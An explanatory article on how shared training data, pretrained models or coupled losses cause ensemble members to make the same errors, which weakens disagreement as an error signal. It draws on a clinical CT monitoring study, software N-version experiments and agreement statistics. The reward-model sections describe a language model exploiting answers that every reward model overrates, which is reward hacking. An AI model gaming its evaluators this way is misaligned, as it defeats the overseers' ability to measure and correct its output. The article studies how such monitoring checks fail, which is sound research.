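# Does shared training weaken ensemble disagreement as a sign of error?

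## How disagreement between models is used to detect errors

Ensemble disagreement is a method for finding a model's likely errors when nobody yet knows the right answers. Several models answer the same question, and a difference between their answers is a warning that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into fixed categories) label the same CT scan of a head. One outputs "bleed" and the other "no bleed". They cannot both be right, so the hospital sends the scan to a radiologist. If both output "no bleed", the method does not flag the scan, even if both are wrong.

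The method depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. Models that learned from the same examples, or that began as copies of one model, may well make the same mistakes.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran this check with five models in place of the second classifier. The five watched a commercial brain-bleed detector, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, on 2,919 scans. The counts came out as follows:

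| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five checkers matched the detector | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one checker differed | 848 | 454 |

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that answer the same question. Here the detector and its checkers form an ensemble of six. Disagreement is any difference between members' outputs on the same input, either different labels or, for numerical outputs, their variance. The spread is the standard deviation of those numerical outputs. The detection rate is the share of a model's errors on which the members disagree. At least one checker differed from the detector on 454 of its 592 errors, a detection rate of 77%. A false alarm is disagreement on an input that the model under check gets right. This happened on 848 of the detector's 2,327 right answers, or 36%.

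Both percentages are based on issuing a warning whenever at least one checker dissents. Fang and colleagues use "false alarm" more narrowly, for cases where the detector was right but very few checkers agreed with it (at most two of the five when it answered "bleed", none when it answered "no bleed"), so their false-alarm rates are between 0.14% and 1.4%. Requiring more checkers to dissent before issuing a warning saves radiologists' time but lets more errors through.

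### Deep ensembles

Identical models never disagree, so the members of an ensemble must differ. For neural networks, the usual method is the deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. The method trains five networks with the same architecture independently on the whole training set, then averages their predictions. Each network starts from its own random initial weights and sees the examples in its own random order.

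Networks trained from different random starts can disagree because many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well, and each start usually leads to a different one. The data push the members towards similar answers near the training examples, but nothing does so farther away, so their answers can diverge there. Consistent with this, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found higher uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. They also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but performance got worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks typically do better with more data. The standard method therefore trains every member on the same examples.

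For numerical predictions, member $m$ of $M$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, which is its own estimate of the noise in the data. With $\mu_*$ for the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The first term is the noise that the members predict, such as the scatter in the scores human raters would give the same text. The second term is the disagreement, which is the square of the spread. If every member's mean is too high by 3, the second term is the same as if every mean were right.

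In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of models on the same data, then asking for the true label of an input that half the committee labels positive and half negative. They drew the committee at random from all the candidate models that fit the examples so far, and they assumed that one candidate was exactly right. Under those assumptions, disagreement means that the data don't yet determine the label, and learning the label of an input that splits a very large committee in half rules out half of the remaining candidates. Deep ensembles don't guarantee either condition, because their training runs are not a random draw from all the models that fit the data, and the architecture may tend not to learn the correct model.

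### Uses of disagreement

The most direct use of disagreement is to refer cases to people. In the CT study, the checkers mostly disagreed on scans with a subtle bleed, or with a calcification or tumour that looks like one, which are plausibly the scans that most need a second look. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues estimated that when 5% of scans have bleeds, reviewing the most doubtful "no bleed" answers would raise accuracy by 0.41% in relative terms, at a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

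Query by committee was a method for active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next. It saves labelling effort if disputed examples teach the model more than random ones do. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the formula for one common score, vote entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_y \frac{v(y)}{C}\log\frac{v(y)}{C},$$

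where $C$ is the number of members and $v(y)$ the number of votes for label $y$. With natural logarithms, five members in full agreement score 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.50 and a 3–2 split 0.67. The algorithm sends the highest-scoring examples to the annotators.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to produce answers that score highly under a reward model, a second network that predicts people's preferences. The language model may find answers that the reward model overrates, and then the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. One remedy is to train several reward models and discount high scores where the models disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One subtracts the variance of the scores, times a constant, from their mean, and the other takes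 the lowest score in the ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found this kind of conservative scoring highly effective against the problem in its experiments. But taking the lowest score helps only if at least one reward model does not overrate the answer.

Disagreement can also flag unusual or adversarial inputs, such as an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks to label ordinary images correctly while disagreeing on randomly perturbed ones, and rejected any input with too little consensus. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this flagged 68.1% of the images from one strong attack that had full access to the networks. But it also flagged 4.6% of clean images and 39.2% of images with harmless random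 noise.

### How members come to share errors

Ensemble members trained independently have their own random seeds and don't influence one another, though they usually learn from the same data. Coupled training also links them through common parameters, a common pretrained starting point, a common loss or common training targets. The shared data and any of these links can lead members to make the same errors, or to disagree for reasons that have little to do with error.

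- The same data. If annotators mislabelled some kind of scan, every model that learns from those labels can pick up the mistake. Fang and colleagues describe their five checkers as independently trained, and Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on the same work, also describes them as independent. Yet all five learned from one public collection of CT scans, and all five started from weights that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers did not know whether the commercial detector had learned from the same scans too.
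- The same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned every copy on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Their reward models therefore began with the same knowledge and the same gaps.
- Shared layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), several reward models use a single language-model encoder, and each adds only one linear layer of its own. Whatever the encoder fails to represent is missing for all of them. The motive is cost: a full ensemble has to keep several large models in memory, a burden that *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to look for cheaper methods.
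- One combined loss. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, contrast training on the average of the members' losses with training on the loss of their average. Say the right answer is 10 and two members output 6 and 14. The average of their squared errors is 16, so independent training pulls both towards 10. Their average output is already 10, so the combined loss is zero and training leaves both where they are. The members now disagree widely on an input that the ensemble gets exactly right.
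- Targets computed from one another. In boosting, each new member tries to correct the errors of the existing ones. If the first outputs 6 where the truth is 10, the second may learn to supply the missing 4. Comparing 6 with 4 would be pointless, since the second model is not giving a second opinion on the original question.

### Accuracy, ranking and trust in agreement

Three questions about an ensemble are easy to confuse: whether its combined answer is more accurate, whether disagreement ranks inputs by their risk of error, and how often the members are wrong when they all agree. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

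Most work on combining models reports accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues, for example, trained ensembles of five small image classifiers on ImageNet. The ensembles classified 68.1% of test images correctly with independent training and 62.7% with the combined loss. These results favor independent training for accuracy, but they don't show whether the members disagreed on the images that the ensemble got wrong.

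Disagreement can rank errors poorly even when the combined predictions are well calibrated. Gleave and Irving's reward models were well calibrated as a group, meaning that summaries they gave a 70% chance of being preferred did win about 70% of the time. But the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and the size of the error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and picking comparisons for labelling by disagreement did no better than picking them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that members fine-tuned from one model are too similar, though they did not test this by pretraining several models. Disagreement ranked scans much better in the CT study, where the detector was wrong on 35% of scans when a checker disagreed with it and on 8.5% when none did.

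Of the 1,617 unanimous answers, 138 were wrong, and this 8.5% error rate is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust agreement. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the checkers failed to catch the detector's error in only 4% of cases, but that is a percentage of all scans, including the many that the detector got right. The same 138 scans make up 23% of the detector's errors.

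Unanimity was also less reliable for "no bleed" than for "bleed". A unanimous "bleed" was wrong on 21 of 653 scans, about 3%, and a unanimous "no bleed" on 117 of 964, about 12%. (This assumes the published counts are sorted by the detector's answer, the only reading that matches the 1,315 scans with a bleed.) These error rates depend on how common bleeds are, and 45% of the test scans had one. If the models behaved the same way on each kind of scan but only 5% had a bleed, a unanimous "no bleed" would be wrong just 0.9% of the time, and a unanimous "bleed" about a third of the time. Error rates from a test set therefore need to be adjusted before they are applied to a hospital ward.

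For a safety check, the error rate under unanimity matters most, because people will look less closely at unanimous answers. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, but a unanimous error can remove the scrutiny that would have caught it. Fang and colleagues warn that full consensus on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. Ranking the disputed scans better does not help catch errors in scans on which the models agree. The problem is probably worse for reward models, since training pushes the language model towards answers that every member of the ensemble scores highly, including answers that every member overrates.

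Making the models more accurate does not necessarily make disagreement better at detecting errors. Suppose retraining fixed half of the 454 errors that the checkers had caught, so that all six models now got those scans right, and changed nothing else. The detector's accuracy would rise from 80% to 87%, but its detection rate would fall from 77% to 62%, because the 138 errors that no checker disputed would remain. Detection rates can differ just as much between two ensembles with equally accurate members, depending on how often the members fail on the same inputs.

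## Why models can be wrong together without disagreeing

Members of an ensemble fail on the same inputs for two broad reasons. Some inputs are hard, so most models get them wrong even if trained independently. Members can also pick up the same mistake from something they share, such as a pretrained model. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between members. This is easiest to see with numerical outputs.

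### Shared and member-specific error

Suppose $J$ reward models score the same answer, whose true quality is $q$. Member $j$ outputs $r_j = q + e_j$, where $e_j$ is its error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split this error into two parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j.$$

The shared error $c$ is the same for every member, while the member-specific error $u_j$ can differ between members. If the true quality is 5 and three members output 9, 8 and 7, one possible split is a shared error of 3 and member-specific errors of 1, 0 and −1. Both the shared and member-specific errors vary from answer to answer and average zero. Afrin and Shihab also assume that all these errors are independent of one another and that the member-specific errors have the same variance, $\mathrm{Var}(u)$.

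The ensemble's combined score is the average of the members' scores, so its error is $\bar e = c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average member-specific error. Averaging leaves $c$ untouched and partly cancels the rest. Since the variances of independent quantities add up,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Disagreement depends on how far each member is from the average:

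$$r_j - \bar r = (q + c + u_j) - (q + c + \bar u) = u_j - \bar u.$$

The shared error drops out, as does the true quality. Disagreement $D$ is the average of the squares of these differences, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The factor $(J-1)/J$ comes from measuring each member against an average that includes its own score.

In a hypothetical ensemble of five models, the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 and the member-specific errors have a standard deviation of 1. The error variance of the average is 9 + 0.2 = 9.2, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. A second ensemble of five has no shared error, but its member-specific errors have a standard deviation of 3, so its error variance is 1.8 and its expected disagreement is 7.2. The second ensemble disagrees nine times as much as the first but has about a fifth of the error variance.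 Adding members to the first would barely help, because its error variance can't fall below 9.

If the two parts of the error are not independent, disagreement carries some information about $c$. In practice they may grow together. For example, an unusual CT scan might push every model in the same wrong direction and also scatter their outputs, so a large spread would be some evidence of a large shared error. Only labelled examples can show whether this holds for a given ensemble, and it may stop holding on new kinds of input.

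Disagreement can also come from differences that don't affect how answers are ranked. If one reward model scores every answer to a question a point lower than the others do, disagreement on that question increases, but the model's top-ranked answer stays the same. Likewise, if every model in the ensemble scores all the answers to a question two points too high, the ranking doesn't change. Shared error does damage when it varies between answers to the same question, because it can then make a worse answer rank first.

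### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Variance is only one statistic, so it's natural to hope that a cleverer one could recover the shared error from the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function $h$ of the question and answer that averages zero over the candidate answers. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

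$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h.$$

Every score is then exactly what it was before, since $q' + e_j' = q + e_j$. (The zero average only preserves the convention that errors average zero. A constant shift would be an offset of the harmless kind.)

For example, suppose half of the answers to a question are long and half are short, and every reward model gives long answers about 8 and short answers about 4. The long answers may be four points better. Or all the answers may have a quality of 6, and every reward model overrates long answers by two points and underrates short ones by two. The scores, the disagreement and the correlations between members are the same in both cases. Adding more answers won't show which case is true, and neither will adding more reward models with the same preference for length.

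Telling the two cases apart takes an outside reference or an extra assumption. The reference could be a human label or an exact check of a math answer, though errors in the reference complicate the measurement. The assumption could be that at least one member doesn't have the preference for length.

In the CT study, 8.5% of unanimous answers were wrong when checked against the true diagnoses. For a new scan without a diagnosis, this figure gives the average risk of error when all six models agree, but you still can't tell from their labels whether they are wrong about that particular scan.

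### Hard inputs

Many models output labels instead of numbers, so the natural question is how often two members are wrong on the same input. Software engineers studied a version of this question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. Some systems acted on the disagreement itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if two programs differed by more than a threshold, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. The cost of writing several versions mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026)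 reports that language models have made code cheap enough for people to experiment with it again.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written separately don't generally fail independently. Engineers had hoped they would, because two programs that each fail on 1% of inputs would then both fail on only 0.01%. Eckhardt and Lee treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. This approach also applies readily to machine learning, where each training run with a new random seed is a draw from all the models that the training procedure might produce.

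Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a model from a given training procedure errs on input $x$. A developer could estimate it by training 100 networks and counting how many get $x$ wrong. The average of $\theta(x)$ over all inputs is the procedure's overall error rate, $p$. If two members are trained independently, the chance that both err on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

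If $\theta$ is the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on a given input, and $p = \mathbb{E}[\theta]$ is its average over inputs, then two independently chosen models both fail on a random input with probability $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$. By the definition of variance, this equals $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, which is above $p^2$ whenever some inputs are harder than others. Failures are independent only if $\theta$ is the same for practically every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

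Models trained without any influence on one another still don't fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60% chance. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If one coin lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, one model's error on an input is evidence that the input is hard, which makes an error by another model more likely.

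Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of $\theta$, so they tried distributions that seemed reasonable. In one of these, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model this takes seventeen programs.

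Much less of the benefit disappears if the aim is only to detect failures. In that same distribution, two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if failures were independent. Yet the second program fails on only about 3% of the inputs that defeat the first, so comparing the two would still expose 97% of failures. A large departure from independence is therefore compatible with a high detection rate. If wrong outputs always match each other, one independently trained checker has a detection rate of

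$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{p},$$

which is low only if most of the errors fall on inputs that most models get wrong.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at UC Irvine to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, a different 200 for each program, they ran it on a million random inputs.

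Knight and Leveson compared the outputs of their 27 programs with those of a reference program, written for an earlier experiment and already tested on several million cases. They needed it because comparing the programs only with each other would not reveal an error they all shared. Two earlier experiments had assumed that an output was right if both versions produced it, so a common error could have passed unnoticed. Knight and Leveson accepted that they too would miss a fault that was in all 27 programs and the reference program, but such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

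Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable succeeded on 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

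The published counts also imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, 26 times the square of the average failure rate. Still, when one program failed, a randomly chosen other program failed on the same test less than 2% of the time, so disagreement between the two would have exposed at least 98% of failures. This figure makes comparison look somewhat better than it should, because one program accounted for half of all the failures and usually failed alone.

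Pairs of programs also varied widely around the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. Another Virginia program failed on 71 tests, always along with the same two Irvine programs. An engineer who picked one of these pairs could have got little or no warning from comparing their outputs. The outputs could still differ when both programs failed, since each program produced 241 results per test and Knight and Leveson counted any discrepancy as a failure. Each of these pairs spans both universities, which rules out the simplest explanation, that students at the same university had learned the same bad habits.

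Some of the shared faults came from misconceptions about mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the experiment. This caused each of the four to fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one failed on the same test only eight times. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and a second to fail 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. A shared misconception can lead programs to fail together almost never or very often, depending on the rest of the program.

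About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be inherently harder, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch the faults unique to one program, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. If so, better testing would make programs more reliable but make disagreement less useful for finding the remaining errors.

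The experiment covered one small problem, and the programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't mean that N-version programming doesn't work. Some proponents of the method criticized the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The finding that matters for machine learning is that keeping developers apart does not guarantee independent failures. The 98% figure probably doesn't apply to machine learning, since these programs almost never failed and machine-learning models often do.

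### Different training procedures

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every program comes from the same development process, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods. If one training procedure has error chances $\theta_A(x)$ and another has $\theta_B(x)$, then independently trained members fail together with probability

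$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one procedure tend to be easy for the other, the members fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller concluded that this is possible in theory.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model from either procedure errs with probability 0.82 on the 10% of inputs that are hard for it and with probability 0.02 on the rest, for an overall error rate of 10%. In a task with two classes, the detection rate depends on how far the two sets of hard inputs overlap:

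- If the same inputs are hard for both procedures, a second member catches 32.4% of the first one's errors.
- If half of each procedure's hard inputs are also hard for the other, it catches 64.4%.
- If the two sets don't overlap at all, it catches 96.4%, which is better than the 90% under independence.

Models built by different procedures can still fail on the same inputs. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that two development processes always differ somewhat, and that this alone is no reason to expect an especially low rate of joint failure. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained five kinds of model, including linear regression, random forests and neural networks, on the same Californian housing data. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlation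 was strong between random forests and XGBoost, which are both based on decision trees. On small photographs, two convolutional networks made similar errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model.

Using a different algorithm often reduced the overlap in these experiments, but on the housing data it never produced the negative relationship that Littlewood and Miller's result allows. Li and colleagues used small samples and didn't try to maximize accuracy, so the exact correlations may not hold for well-tuned models. Part of the correlation may also have nothing to do with the algorithms. If a house sold for an unusual price for reasons missing from the data, every model will miss in the same direction.

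### Coupled training

The formulas for $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]$ both assume that members' errors are independent once the input is fixed. Salako and Strigini dropped this assumption for software, because even separate teams may use the same reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. Coupled training violates it too. Two members fine-tuned from one pretrained model may both err on an input because that model lacked knowledge that other pretrained models have.

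A simple way to represent this is a correlation $\kappa$ between two members' errors at a fixed input. Let both members have the same $\theta(x)$, and let $\kappa$ be the same for every input. A right-or-wrong outcome with error chance $\theta$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, so at a given input

$$P(\text{both wrong} \mid x) = \theta^2 + \kappa\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

Subtracting this from $\theta$ gives the chance that the first member is wrong and the second is right. In a task with two classes, these are exactly the errors that disagreement catches. Averaged over inputs, they make up a share

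$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

of all inputs, and dividing by $p$ gives the detection rate. With independent training $\kappa = 0$. If the members always make the same errors $\kappa = 1$, and disagreement catches nothing.

In the earlier made-up example, a procedure has $\theta = 0.02$ on 90% of inputs and $\theta = 0.82$ on the other 10%. The error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, and $\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]$ is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676. With independent training, disagreement therefore catches errors on 0.10 − 0.0676 = 3.24% of inputs, or 32.4% of a member's errors. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 halves both percentages.

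| Two members, each wrong on 10% of inputs | Both wrong | Share of errors caught | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent errors | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Independent training ($\kappa = 0$) | 6.8% | 32.4% | 7.2% |
| Coupled training ($\kappa = 0.5$) | 8.4% | 16.2% | 8.7% |

Most of the loss here comes from the hard inputs rather than coupling. If errors were fully independent, disagreement would catch 90% of them. The uneven difficulty of the inputs lowers this to 32.4% even when the members share nothing beyond their training procedure, and coupling then halves it. These proportions depend on the numbers chosen. If $\theta$ were 0.10 for every input, disagreement would catch 90% of errors under independent training and 45% with a $\kappa$ of 0.5, so coupling would cause all of the loss.

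Coupling also halves the false alarms. When two equally accurate members disagree in a two-class task, exactly one is wrong, and each is equally likely to be wrong. This is true for any $\kappa$ below 1. Someone who looked only at the disputed inputs would therefore see fewer of them but no deterioration, because the member under check would still be wrong on half. The extra errors would all be on inputs where the members agree.

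Adding checkers helps if they are independently trained. With four checkers instead of one in the example, and a warning whenever at least one disagrees with the model, the detection rate rises from 32.4% to 63%. The false-alarm rate also rises, from 3.6% to 9.6% of the model's right answers. But no number of checkers will catch an error on an input where $\theta = 1$, since every model from the procedure gets it wrong.

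The correlation $\kappa$ depends on which models count as possible members. Suppose that on a certain input, half of all pretrained models lead to fine-tuned members that err 90% of the time, and the other half lead to members that err 10% of the time. Across all pretrained models, $\theta = 0.5$. Two members from different pretrained models both err with probability 0.25. Two members from the same one both err with probability (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.64. But a developer who uses only one pretrained model would see members that err independently at a fixed input, with a $\theta$ of either 0.9 or 0.1. To that developer, a gap in the pretrained model would look like a hard input. The developer can reveal the difference by training members from another pretrained model, but not by training more from the same one.

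#### Lower error rates through sharing

So far $\theta$ has stayed fixed while $\kappa$ changed, but sharing may lower $\theta$ too. In an example from Salako and Strigini, sending every team a correction to the specification removes a likely cause of failure from all their programs, but might also lead the teams to see the problem in the same way. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Boeing chose not to use diverse software on its 777 aircraft partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

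A good pretrained model could have a similar effect. Suppose it reduced $\theta$ from 0.02 to 0 on the easy inputs and from 0.82 to 0.6 on the hard ones, but raised $\kappa$ to 0.5. Each member's error rate would fall from 10% to 6%. Disagreement would detect only 20% of a member's errors, down from 32.4% with independent training. But both members would be wrong on 4.8% of inputs instead of 6.8%, and their error rate when they agree would fall from 7.2% to 4.9%. Because the detection rate can fall even as agreement becomes more reliable, a comparison of coupled and independent training should also report the members' error rates and their error rate when they agree.

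#### Tasks with more than two classes

With only two classes, two wrong members must give the same answer. With more classes, they can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement still exposes the error. Eckhardt and Lee counted both identical and different wrong answers as coincident errors, because they were concerned with critical systems and assumed that nothing could adequately take over after a detected failure. For a hospital that can refer a disputed scan to a radiologist, only identical wrong answers are dangerous.

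How much extra classes help depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the members in the example are independently trained and choose among ten classes. If each wrong label is equally likely, two wrong members choose the same label only a ninth of the time, and the detection rate rises from 32.4% to 92.5%. If each hard input has one wrong label that nearly all mistaken models choose, the extra classes make almost no difference. The two-class formula therefore gives the lowest detection rate for a given $\theta$ and $\kappa$. Coupling could also make members more likely to choose the same wrong label, but a $\kappa$ based only on whether answers are right or wrong would not measure this.

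With numerical or free-text outputs, members can also disagree when all of them are right. Littlewood and colleagues say that a dissenting vote doesn't prove a program has a fault, partly because correct programs occasionally disagree. Two language models might answer a question correctly in different words, and comparing their exact text would count this as a disagreement even though neither made an error.

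## How the independence of the error signal is measured

Anyone with a set of labelled inputs can count how often two models err together. Researchers turn these counts into several different statistics, which can point in opposite directions for the same models. Suppose models A and B each label the same 1,000 inputs in a two-class task. Each is wrong on 100 inputs, and both are wrong on 45:

| | B right | B wrong |
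|---|---|---|
| A right | 845 | 55 |
| A wrong | 55 | 45 |

If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 10 inputs. The common measures come out as follows:

| Measure | A and B | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 55% | 90% |
| Disagreements | 110 | 180 |
| Error rate when they agree | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Phi correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa of correctness | 0.39 | 0 |
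| Yule's Q | 0.85 | 0 |
| Effective number of members | 1.44 | 2 |

The detection rate matters most to someone who uses B to check A, but it depends on B's accuracy as well as on the overlap. If errors are independent, the detection rate equals B's accuracy, so a checker that is right 70% of the time catches 70% of A's errors. The number of disagreements is harder to interpret, because a small number can still include almost all the errors. Two models that each err independently on 1% of inputs disagree on only about 20 inputs in 1,000, far fewer than the 110 here, but those disagreements include 99% of their errors.

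The phi correlation, $\phi$, is the ordinary correlation between two lists of zeros and ones, with a one for each error. If the models' error rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$,

$$\phi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}.$$

Here that is (0.045 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.39. When both models have the same error rate $p$, a little algebra gives

$$\text{detection rate} = (1-p)(1-\phi).$$

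For equally accurate models, $\phi$ is the share of the detection rate that the overlap in their errors removes. B would catch 90% of A's errors if the two models' errors were independent, and the overlap removes 39% of that rate.

Cohen's kappa starts from how often the models are both right or both wrong. This happens on 89% of inputs, against 82% expected by chance. The excess of 7 points is 39% of the 18 points that were possible. Kappa equals $\phi$ whenever the two models are equally accurate. (It is a different quantity from the $\kappa$ of the previous section, which was a correlation at one fixed input.)

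Yule's Q multiplies the two cells where the models match and compares the result with the product of the other two cells:

$$Q = \frac{845 \times 45 - 55 \times 55}{845 \times 45 + 55 \times 55} = 0.85.$$

A Q of 0.85 does not mean 85% overlap. Q also rises with accuracy. If each model erred on only 1% of inputs and $\phi$ were still 0.39, Q would be 0.98, although the detection rate would be slightly higher, at 61%.

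All three statistics are less useful when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose B errs on only 20 inputs, all of them among A's 100 errors. Then $\phi$ is 0.43, kappa is 0.31 and Q is 1, its maximum. B now catches 80% of A's errors, so $\phi$ and the detection rate have both risen. A catches none of B's errors, but the three statistics can't show this difference because they are the same whichever model is the checker.

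### Error consistency and CAPA

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers and called the result error consistency. They wanted to know whether image classifiers and people find the same images hard. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies,

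$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \text{error consistency} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and a negative value means less. On images such as line drawings and silhouettes, the errors of sixteen convolutional networks were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18, had the highest value, 0.793.

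Geirhos and colleagues caution that kappa still depends on the models' accuracies, even though it corrects for them. Two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be both right or both wrong on at most $1 - |a_1 - a_2|$ of inputs, so if one is 90% accurate and the other 98%, kappa can't exceed 0.31. On a small test set, kappa can also be high by chance even when the models' errors are independent. Geirhos and colleagues simulated independent observers to find how much kappa varies by chance, because the standard formula for its confidence interval is wrong.

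Researchers disagree about whether kappa or $\phi$ is better. Geirhos and colleagues left out ordinary correlation because earlier work had found it unsuitable for measuring agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers $\phi$ because kappa combines how common errors are with how strongly they are related. The choice makes no difference when models are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, $\phi$ is the right quantity for formulas about averaging, but for error detection, reporting the detection rate in each direction is simpler.

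With more than two possible answers, error consistency has a larger flaw, because it counts two different wrong answers as a match. A simple supplement is to measure how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each question has four options and the wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, this share would be 33% by chance. The figure can mislead on its own, since two models with only three joint errors could score 100% while their disagreement still exposed nearly all of their mistakes.

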